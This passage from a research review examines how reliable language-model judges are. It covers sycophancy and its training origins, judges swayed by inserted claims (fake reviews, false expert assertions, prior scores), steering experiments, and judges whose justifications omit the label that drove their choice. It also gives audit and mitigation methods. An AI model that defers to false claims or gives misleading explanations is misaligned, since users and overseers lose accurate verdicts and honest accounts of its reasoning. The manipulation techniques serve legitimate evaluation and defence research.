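The model does not specify the source of b. For sycophancy, the usually suspected cause is preference training, in which developers train a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025), in *PARROT*, report that Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being marked as better by about 6%.

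Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference could grow during training. A reward model first learns to predict which answers people prefer. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

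where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false claim always earns g more reward than correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βg). If βg = 1, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time. As in the threshold model, the push matters most where the model was undecided.

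Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received more reward on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on these questions and fell on the others.

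The arithmetic nearly guarantees the second result. The first may partly reflect ordinary error, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer will sometimes score the wrong one higher whatever the user thinks. Scoring the same replies without the user's suggestion would show how much of the preference comes from agreement with the user.

Evidence from OLMo 3 7B only partly supports the idea that human preferences are the whole cause of sycophancy. If they were, sycophancy should appear only at the preference stage of training, and only when the data reward it. Researchers can check this in open models, whose developers publish versions from each stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage, which fits this explanation.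 But *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports minimal sign of sycophancy in the preference pairs, and filtering out 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

Most of those pairs contain no human judgement, because a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred answer and a weak model, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* describes 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers. Each model's sycophancy closely followed the ratio between its two teachers' rates of sycophancy. A model can apparently pick up sycophancy from whichever teacher wrote the preferred answers, even when those answers look neutral.

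Preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause in other model families either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that most of the increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came before preference training, which added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, already accepted the framing of users' questions.

Researchers disagree about how sycophantic base models are. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that they often abandon correct answers under pressure, while *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which they rarely did so when the user merely challenged the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an older version of the dispute, in which a finding of sycophancy in pretrained models failed to replicate on OpenAI's base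 models. Base models are hard to test because they aren't trained to hold a conversation, and some of their replies are malformed. Preference training therefore seems to amplify sycophancy in some model families, but it probably isn't the only source in any of them.

### Features that usually go with good work

Preference training might also reward answers for seeming good, since people sometimes choose a well-written wrong answer over a correct one. But a judge model could learn to favor such answers from ordinary text alone, where citations and confident wording often accompany correct answers. If the judge used these features only as clues to correctness, they should stop affecting its verdicts once it has the correct answer. Yet even when given the reference answer, GPT-4o rejected many correct answers that expressed doubt.

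Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how such clues affected seven judges' scores. They edited 4,500 answers to benchmark questions, adding a statement or altering the style without changing the facts. The table shows average score changes for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 1 to 10, calculated from the published scores.

| What the experimenters added | Change in score |
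|---|---|
| A claim that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| An attribution to GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| An attribution to GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| A claim that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 |
| A claim that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

All seven judges lowered their scores for unfavourable clues much more than they raised them for favourable ones. This may be partly sensible, because anyone promoting an answer would mention good reviews, while bad reviews are more informative if they are real. But someone promoting an answer could just as easily claim it had been carefully revised, and that claim raised the score.

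Learned associations can explain either result after the fact. Perhaps boasts about reviews often appear with advertising in the training text, and mentions of revision with good editing. To test this, researchers would have to count how often each phrase accompanies good and bad answers in the training data and predict the scores from those counts. Failed predictions would be evidence against the explanation.

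### Negation and assertions

Poor handling of negation could explain some of the contradictions between opposite questions. The strongest evidence is that small models agreed that a man should rob a store about as often as they agreed that he should not. But verdicts also change without negation. GPT-4o called many more German consumer clauses void when asked "Is the clause void?" than when it chose between "void" and "valid". A fairer test would pair "Is this comment toxic?" with both "Is this comment not toxic?" and "Is this comment harmless?" If both pairs produced the same number of contradictions, negation would not be the main problem.

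A judge may also accept whatever the prompt asserts. Çelebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once on their own and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who is confident that option B is correct. GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong option 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. The probability it gave to the asserted option rose by 0.69 on average.

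The change in confidence that Çelebi and colleagues report is a change in the probability that the model will write a particular letter. That probability would rise just as much if the model internally represented the right answer but deferred to the expert. Other evidence suggests that models do something closer to treating assertions as facts. They followed doctored laws that no user had endorsed, and notes about faulty work had much less effect when they included a request for the judge to verify the faults. But Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score for an answer when told that reviewers liked it, so it doesn't simply accept every claim.

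The effect also varied by subject. In results that appear to be GPT-4's, the model accepted the false claim 94% of the time in international law and 43% in elementary mathematics. Çelebi and colleagues conclude that models comply most where they are least certain, but without the claim the model answered 85% of the law questions correctly, well above GPT-4's average. A likelier reason is that a model can redo a sum but has no comparable way to check a point of law.

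### Inside the model

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether these causes work through one mechanism or several, so some have looked at the models' internal states. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues used the value-laden rewrites described earlier, along with wordings that stressed immediate or distant consequences and wordings that described an option more vividly. Stressing when consequences would occur flipped 23% to 38% of decisions, compared with 16% to 23% for plain paraphrases. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than plain paraphrases did.

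They then examined the model's internal state just before it answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the internal state at any layer into scores for possible next words. They used it to measure how far each wording moved the scores towards the other option. Cases where the verdict flipped looked like the others in the early and middle layers, then separated sharply in the last few. For value-laden wording, small differences appeared from the middle layers onwards.

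This is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. The researchers sorted the two groups by final answer, so the groups have to differ at the last layer, and early layers may hold the relevant information in a form the lens can't read. Hwang and colleagues also infer a separate pathway for each type of wording. Stressing time, for instance, brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral 7B. But the rewrites contained phrases such as "right now", so merely reading them might produce the same words.

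They also found that most flips in Mistral came with a large change in the probability of each option, and took this as a sign that value-laden wording does more than add noise. This inference calls for caution because, under the threshold model, a judge with little randomness goes from almost never accepting a text to almost always accepting it as soon as the text crosses the pass mark, even if the wording moved it only slightly. In Mistral, about four-fifths of the flips caused by plain paraphrases also came with large changes in probability.

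Xu and colleagues went further and changed the internal states. In three open judges, they compared the state for each plain answer with the state for its altered version, which gave a direction v for each type of clue. They then added a multiple of it to the state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Adding the direction to a plain answer's state lowered the score, much as the unfavourable clue had. Subtracting it from an altered answer's state brought the score back towards its original level. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. A direction for a different type of clue had less than half the effect of the matching one, but more than a random one, so the mechanisms for different clues seem to partly overlap.

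These interventions show that the directions can control the score but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not that the judge normally uses them. They also can't establish whether a response is a fault, because any judge that reads a note about bad reviews must represent it somehow.

Sycophancy may not have a single internal form either. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. They trained a simple classifier on models' internal states from one kind and tested it on the other. Its score is the chance it ranks a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Gemma 3 12B, a classifier trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

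Steering gave a similar result. The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were nearly parallel in Gemma and nearly perpendicular in Llama. Removing one kind from a model therefore may not remove the other. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) and *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describe other ways to find such directions and steer with them.

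### Does the judge's explanation reveal the cause?

Few users can inspect a model's internal states, but most can read the reasons it gives for a verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether those reasons mention a clue that affected the verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers to each of 100 questions and between the two stories in each of 100 pairs. The clue was a line in the prompt giving either who had written each text or its date, 1950 or 2025.

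GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as the new one and 42% of the time when it was labeled as the old one. No justification from either model mentioned the labels; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A reader who saw only the justification would not learn that the date had affected the choice, though preferring a recent answer can be reasonable on a factual question.

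The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The experiment shows that judges give misleading explanations after choosing, but it did not test what they would write if they had to reason first.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open judges pairs of summaries with the same content and switched the labels for what kind of system had written them. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations still differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are puzzlingly high, because two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5 by the paper's formula. They may be the share of explanations that changed noticeably rather than the average size of the change.

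When the judge does reason first, its reasoning sometimes shows what influenced the verdict. In the experiment with expert notes, one judge confirmed that the work was correct and then wrote that it would defer to the expert. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic, but in some cases the models reached the user's answer through calculation errors, contradictions or one-sided arguments. In three open models, the tendency to agree rose and fell during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. An explanation that names the clue is therefore good evidence that the clue affected the verdict, but an explanation that omits it is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

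### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Larger and newer models usually follow false claims less often. Çelebi and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 followed the false expert 94% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 69% with 7 billion and 36% with 14 billion. GPT-4o mini followed 18% of the claims and GPT-5 followed 4%. Size can't be the only reason, since GPT-4o mini is presumably much smaller than GPT-4, which followed 80%. Shapira and colleagues cite older studies in which sycophancy rose with size. Both findings could be right if larger models are better at recalling facts and also at predicting what a user wants to hear.

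*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence for judges. It compares four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 62% for the next size and 68% for the largest. On another set, PandaLM, the largest was no more accurate than the smallest. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a statistically significant difference.

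Swapping the order of the two answers on LLMBar changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 12% to 15% of MiniMax's. Measured bias towards padded answers fell from 55% to about 13%. But the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the highest rate of the four MiniMax releases, so a newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. Some of MiniMax's changes may be noise, because its repeated votes agreed less closely than Qwen3's did.

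Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96), but they weren't necessarily less biased. In the threshold model, a judge that separates good texts from bad ones more clearly has a larger σ. If σ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while b, the credit the judge gives for wording, stays at 0.1, the flip rate falls from 19% to 10%.

Other studies disagree about how much model size matters. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in judges as different as GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 4.6, but it measured the bias differently from Yang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues write that the response to unfavourable clues didn't track model size, yet their figures show average drops of 0.85 to 0.94 points for the three smallest judges, 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. In the legal trials, strong models resisted one-sided arguments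 but still favoured the better advocate.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues report that rewording flipped 86% of decisions by Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 29% for the 8B version. Random choices between two options would normally produce far fewer flips than 86%, so something other than instability probably contributed, such as a difference in how the team ran or selected the cases.

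Results on reasoning conflict even more. Reasoning was associated with steadier verdicts in *Jagged Judges* and roughly halved Grok 4.1's instability on moral dilemmas. But in *Framing Matters*, telling Qwen2.5 7B to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 32% to 58%. A partial explanation, given in an appendix, is that such prompts also changed the answers to the original, unreframed cases. If Hwang and colleagues compared the new answers with original answers produced without the instruction, many of the flips came from the instruction rather than the framing.

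Tapwal and colleagues also found that a prompt meant to help the judge reason made confident wording more influential. Making one of two summaries sound more confident moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it, but 8% to 14% when the prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may not have reasoned through these criteria before deciding. The confident summary may well have seemed more fluent, which would have counted in its favour.

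Much of the favourable evidence comes from models trained to reason at length, while these unfavourable results come from small models given an instruction in the prompt. That difference could explain much of the conflict, but not all of it, because some trained reasoning models still leaned towards yes or no. Researchers would need to settle this by running the same judge on the same matched pairs with reasoning on and off, and measuring a separate repeat baseline for each setting.

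## How can the effect be measured and reduced?

Anyone who relies on a judge can measure how much wording affects its verdicts without knowing the cause. Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject contract clauses and wants to know whether a drafter's favourable wording makes approval more likely. It could run an audit in six steps:

1. Write matched pairs based on the clauses that the company actually reviews, including plenty of borderline ones. Each pair has a plain version and a favourably worded version with the same legal content and roughly the same length.
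2. Ask at least two lawyers, working separately, whether both versions should get the same answer to the question the model will answer. Drop or rewrite any pair if a lawyer says no.
3. Run both versions of every pair through the model, then run each again unchanged and with the same settings.
4. Compare the flip rate between versions with the repeat baseline.
5. Count the flips in each direction and test whether chance could explain the imbalance.
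6. Add pairs that differ in substance, such as a liability cap at the price "payable" and one at the price "paid", and check that the verdict changes to the right one.

Elkins and Chun point out that without the lawyers' check, a flip may only reflect a legitimate difference in meaning. Software can do only part of this check. Bellibatlu and colleagues automatically checked that their paired instructions offered the same answers and did not reverse the question, but no independent person or model confirmed that the 40 pairs asked for the same judgement. Differences in length can also distort the results, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* limits them in its dataset when it tests for other biases.

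*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) offers a useful model for the pairs that differ in substance. Its judges had to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. For each such answer, Shah and colleagues wrote another with an earlier date, when the old standard was still in force. They also included answers citing an old standard that had been updated but not replaced. A judge that objects to every old document would catch all the outdated citations but also reject these correct answers. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

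### How many runs?

Yagubyan had each judge compare the same answers 50 times to find how many runs a stable verdict takes. The 13.6% average reported earlier combines 14 stable tasks, where 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority, with 15 unstable ones, where 23.6% did. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the share of differing verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

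A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs raised it to 95%. On the unstable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. These figures measure how stable the verdicts are, and a stable verdict can still be wrong.

The baseline rate at which verdicts change on a rerun differs widely between judges. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran 500 comparisons with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed. Claude Opus 4.8 was much steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where it judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving files unread. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them.

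Individual verdicts can change even when the overall result is stable. In Yorke's rerun, the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. Ayyagari similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same overall winner in all ten reruns of 50 comparisons, although its verdict varied on ten of those comparisons.

Running the same prompt repeatedly reduces noise but does not remove a consistent effect of wording, and on close calls it can enlarge that effect. For example, if favourable wording raises a clause's chance of approval in a single run from 45% to 55%, it raises the chance of approval by a majority of 11 runs from 37% to 63%.

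### A worked example

Suppose the company tests 200 matched pairs. The favourable wording turns 30 rejections into approvals and 10 approvals into rejections, so the flip rate is 40/200, or 20%. Rerunning each version unchanged flips 24 of its 200 verdicts, so the repeat baseline is 12%. The net shift is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points towards approval.

If the wording had no effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures the imbalance using only the pairs that flipped:

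χ² = (n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The 95% interval for the net shift runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the company has good evidence of a bias but only a rough idea of its size. If the 200 pairs come from only 20 contracts, though, they are not independent, so the company should calculate the interval by resampling whole contracts.

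This test misses effects that cancel out. With 20 flips each way, the statistic would be zero, although the flip rate would still be 8 points above the baseline. To test that excess, the company can apply the same formula to the number of pairs that flipped only on rewording and the number that flipped only on rerunning. If no pair flipped both times, those counts are 40 and 24, and the statistic is (40 − 24)² / 64 = 4 (p ≈ 0.05). If all 24 pairs that flipped on rerunning also flipped on rewording, the counts are 16 and 0, and the statistic is 16² / 16 = 16 (p < 0.001).

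If a clause's chance of approval is p in one version and q in the other, the flip rate is expected to exceed the average baseline by (p − q)², a special case of a formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give. Wording that raises the chance of approval from 30% to 60% therefore adds only 9 points to the flip rate, so the 8-point excess does not mean that wording affected 8% of the clauses.

Noise can make a judge seem less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries. When they called the model directly, its ratings agreed 99.8% of the time on repeated prompts and 79.2% of the time across two wordings, a gap of 20.6 points. When they ran it through agent software, both agreement rates fell, to 68.4% and 56.0%, but the gap shrank to 12.4 points. An auditor should report both agreement rates and test the judge in the software where it will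 be used.

### Warning the judge

Warning a model to ignore persuasion is easy, but the measured effects vary. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 14B this warning while it graded wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The warning partly reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did not help against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to inflate scores further. However, no appeal had raised the model's average score on these problems by more than 1.8%, so there was little inflation for any remedy to remove.

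Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of warning models not to be influenced by an earlier review. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark of 4. These prompts lowered acceptance by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 points for GPT-4.1.

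The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1: a warning to disregard earlier scores, and an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step. They tested these on one of the texts and on 219 business messages, which the model had to classify as complying with the rules or not. For the messages, the earlier review gave a wrong label.

| Prompt | Change in score when an earlier score is shown | Messages: accuracy without the wrong label | Messages: accuracy with the wrong label | Extra tokens when scoring |
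|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | – |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 6.2% |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 17.7% |

The warning did not prevent the effect on the scores, but it eliminated the average loss of accuracy on the messages. It also raised the text's score from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt gave no earlier score, so a company that adds a warning can't compare its new scores with its old ones.

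Ignoring earlier labels also has a drawback when they are informative. The experimenters deliberately supplied wrong labels here, but the original classifier had labeled 49.7% of the full set of 441 messages correctly. According to the published figures, GPT-4.1 on its own labeled 48.8% correctly. A warning that made GPT-4.1 ignore the classifier's real labels would discard labels about as accurate as its own.

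Shah and colleagues found another side effect, which is that an incomplete amendment record can make judges miss outdated citations they would otherwise catch. They gave judges the titles, dates and summaries of the cited standard and a newer one, with and without an amendment record from which they had deleted some replacements. Adding the record cut the number of outdated citations caught, out of 24, from 23 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13 to 0 for Gemma 4 26B. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. However, the other three judges also went back to raising false alarms about standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A lawyer who gives a model a list of contract amendments faces the same choice between missed changes and false alarms.

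Instructions meant to reduce bias can increase it. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one style of answer label, telling the judges to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

### Changing the question

Asking a model both "Is this clause fair?" and "Is this clause unfair?" doubles the number of queries and exposes contradictions, but it doesn't show which answer is right. If the company refers every contradiction to a person, the workload depends on the model. At the rates reported earlier for opposite questions, the company would refer about 6% of items with GPT-5 and about 60% with Qwen 2.5 3B. The check would also miss some errors, because a model swayed by a drafter's praise for a clause can still answer both questions consistently.

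Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model resolve such conflicts itself. The model answers the question as asked, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. It uses both versions to write guidelines for a fair and consistent answer, then revises its first answer to follow them. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

Lim and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions about social stereotypes. They measured how much a model's bias differed between positively and negatively worded questions. On BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average and overall bias by 93%.

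These figures may overstate how much the method would help a judge. Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ questions for which "unknown" was the right answer, so a model that always answered "unknown" would have scored perfectly. BBQ also has questions that supply the missing evidence, and a test on those would show whether DeFrame makes models ignore that evidence.

The opposite framing may also contribute less than the method's name suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, revising the answer with guidelines alone reduced the difference from 12.3 to 3.4 points on questions about disability and from 6.0 to 0.8 on questions about race. Adding the opposite framing reduced the difference further on questions about disability, to 0.2, and slightly on questions about gender, from 2.8 to 2.5, but did not change it on questions about race.

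Another way to reduce sycophancy is to turn the user's statement into a question. Dubois and colleagues tested two versions of this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the answering model rewrote the statement first, and in the other a separate model did. Both reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The separate rewriter worked best but required an extra call. The grades again measured agreeableness, not whether verdicts became more accurate.

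A careless rewriter could also remove evidence. If a buyer writes "I had paid two instalments when the machine failed, and I think the cap is unfair", the rewriter should drop the opinion but keep the mention of the payments, which may determine how much the buyer can recover. A remedy for sycophancy could also overcorrect, since Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to side against confident users on contested questions. Tests of any such remedy should therefore include users who are right, to check that the judge still agrees with them.

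Using fewer grades may also reduce the effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed coherence ratings from five grades to "high" and "low", the average loss of agreement from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. However, two grades carry less information, and rewording can still change the ratings of texts near the boundary.

### Hiding labels, swapping order and adding judges

Removing the author's name, earlier scores and endorsements is more dependable than warning the model about them, because the model can't respond to labels it never sees. It also requires no extra computation. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant information where the workflow allows. The company should also rename files that contain any of these details, though the author's style may still reveal who wrote the text. If an expert has endorsed the text, the person who makes the final decision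 can weigh the endorsement separately.

Evaluators can cancel a constant preference for one position in pairwise choices by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of comparisons and can leave many pairs undecided. It would have produced ties on at least 38% of JudgeBench pairs for GPT-4o-mini, because swapping the answers changed its verdict. Changing the labels requires no second comparison but is less effective. In Padolsey's tests of eight models, the judges chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, and neutral labels such as "ID_123" lowered the bias by 4 to 7 points without removing it.

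Using several judges helps less than the number of votes suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every two judges' errors have the same correlation ρ, then n votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so nine votes worth two imply a correlation of about 0.44. A panel also can't cancel a bias that all its members share. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested all penalized good answers with invented references, so a panel of them would too. Yang and colleagues propose measuring both the correlation between judges' errors and the gain from combining their votes, which would show a company whether the extra calls are worth paying for.

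A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful verdicts, because disagreement among the judges in *Jagged Judges* was the best single-run predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure. A company could accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to a person, though unanimous judges can still all make the same mistake.

### Narrow questions and stripped texts

A lawyer who asks narrow questions about a contract, as Nogacki advises, can also make the answers easier to check by putting each question in a separate prompt and requiring the model to quote the words it relies on. A program can then check whether the quotation appears in the contract, and the lawyer can check whether it supports the answer.

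The same procedure works for arguments. A user can ask which premises support the conclusion, whether the conclusion would follow if they were true, and what evidence the text gives for each premise, instead of asking "Is this argument strong?" A model that credits a bare assertion with scientific support would then have to quote evidence that the text doesn't contain.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Shah and colleagues required their judges to name the outdated document and give a reason. With a correct amendment record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would have done the same. Without the record, every false alarm about an updated standard involved two documents with nearly identical titles, so the judges may have taken the similarity as evidence that one had replaced the other. Requiring a quotation would make this kind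 of shortcut easier to spot but would not prevent it.

Narrow questions don't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models decided whether an answer met a single marking criterion. Over five runs on one set of answers, a specialised model called Jev changed its verdict at least once in 2.9% of cases. A language model called Luna judged 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times in 71. Scores for single criteria also differ from those in a combined rubric. Padolsey reports that a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it judged clarity alone, but 4 when it judged other criteria at the same time.

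None of these experiments compares narrow and general questions on plain and persuasive versions of the same contract, so the idea that narrow questions reduce the effect of a drafter's praise is reasonable but unconfirmed.

Nogacki's other suggestion, comparing the full text with a stripped version, is also untested. A lawyer would delete self-praise and decorative citations but keep every definition, number, condition, exception and cross-reference. In an argument, the premises, the evidence and any hedge that limits a claim should stay. Deleting passages is safer than having a model summarize the text, because a summary might turn "payable" into "paid". A program can confirm that the stripped version contains only words from the original, in the same order.

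The lawyer then runs both versions several times with the same question. Suppose the model calls a clause fair in 9 of 10 runs on the full text but only 3 of 10 on the stripped one. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference this large (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples). The lawyer can look for the passage that changed the verdict by restoring the deleted passages one at a time and, as a control, putting neutral sentences of the same length in their place. If the passage was praise, the lawyer should rely on the stripped version. If it was a recital that both parties had taken legal advice, the full text may have produced the better verdict, provided the recital is true.
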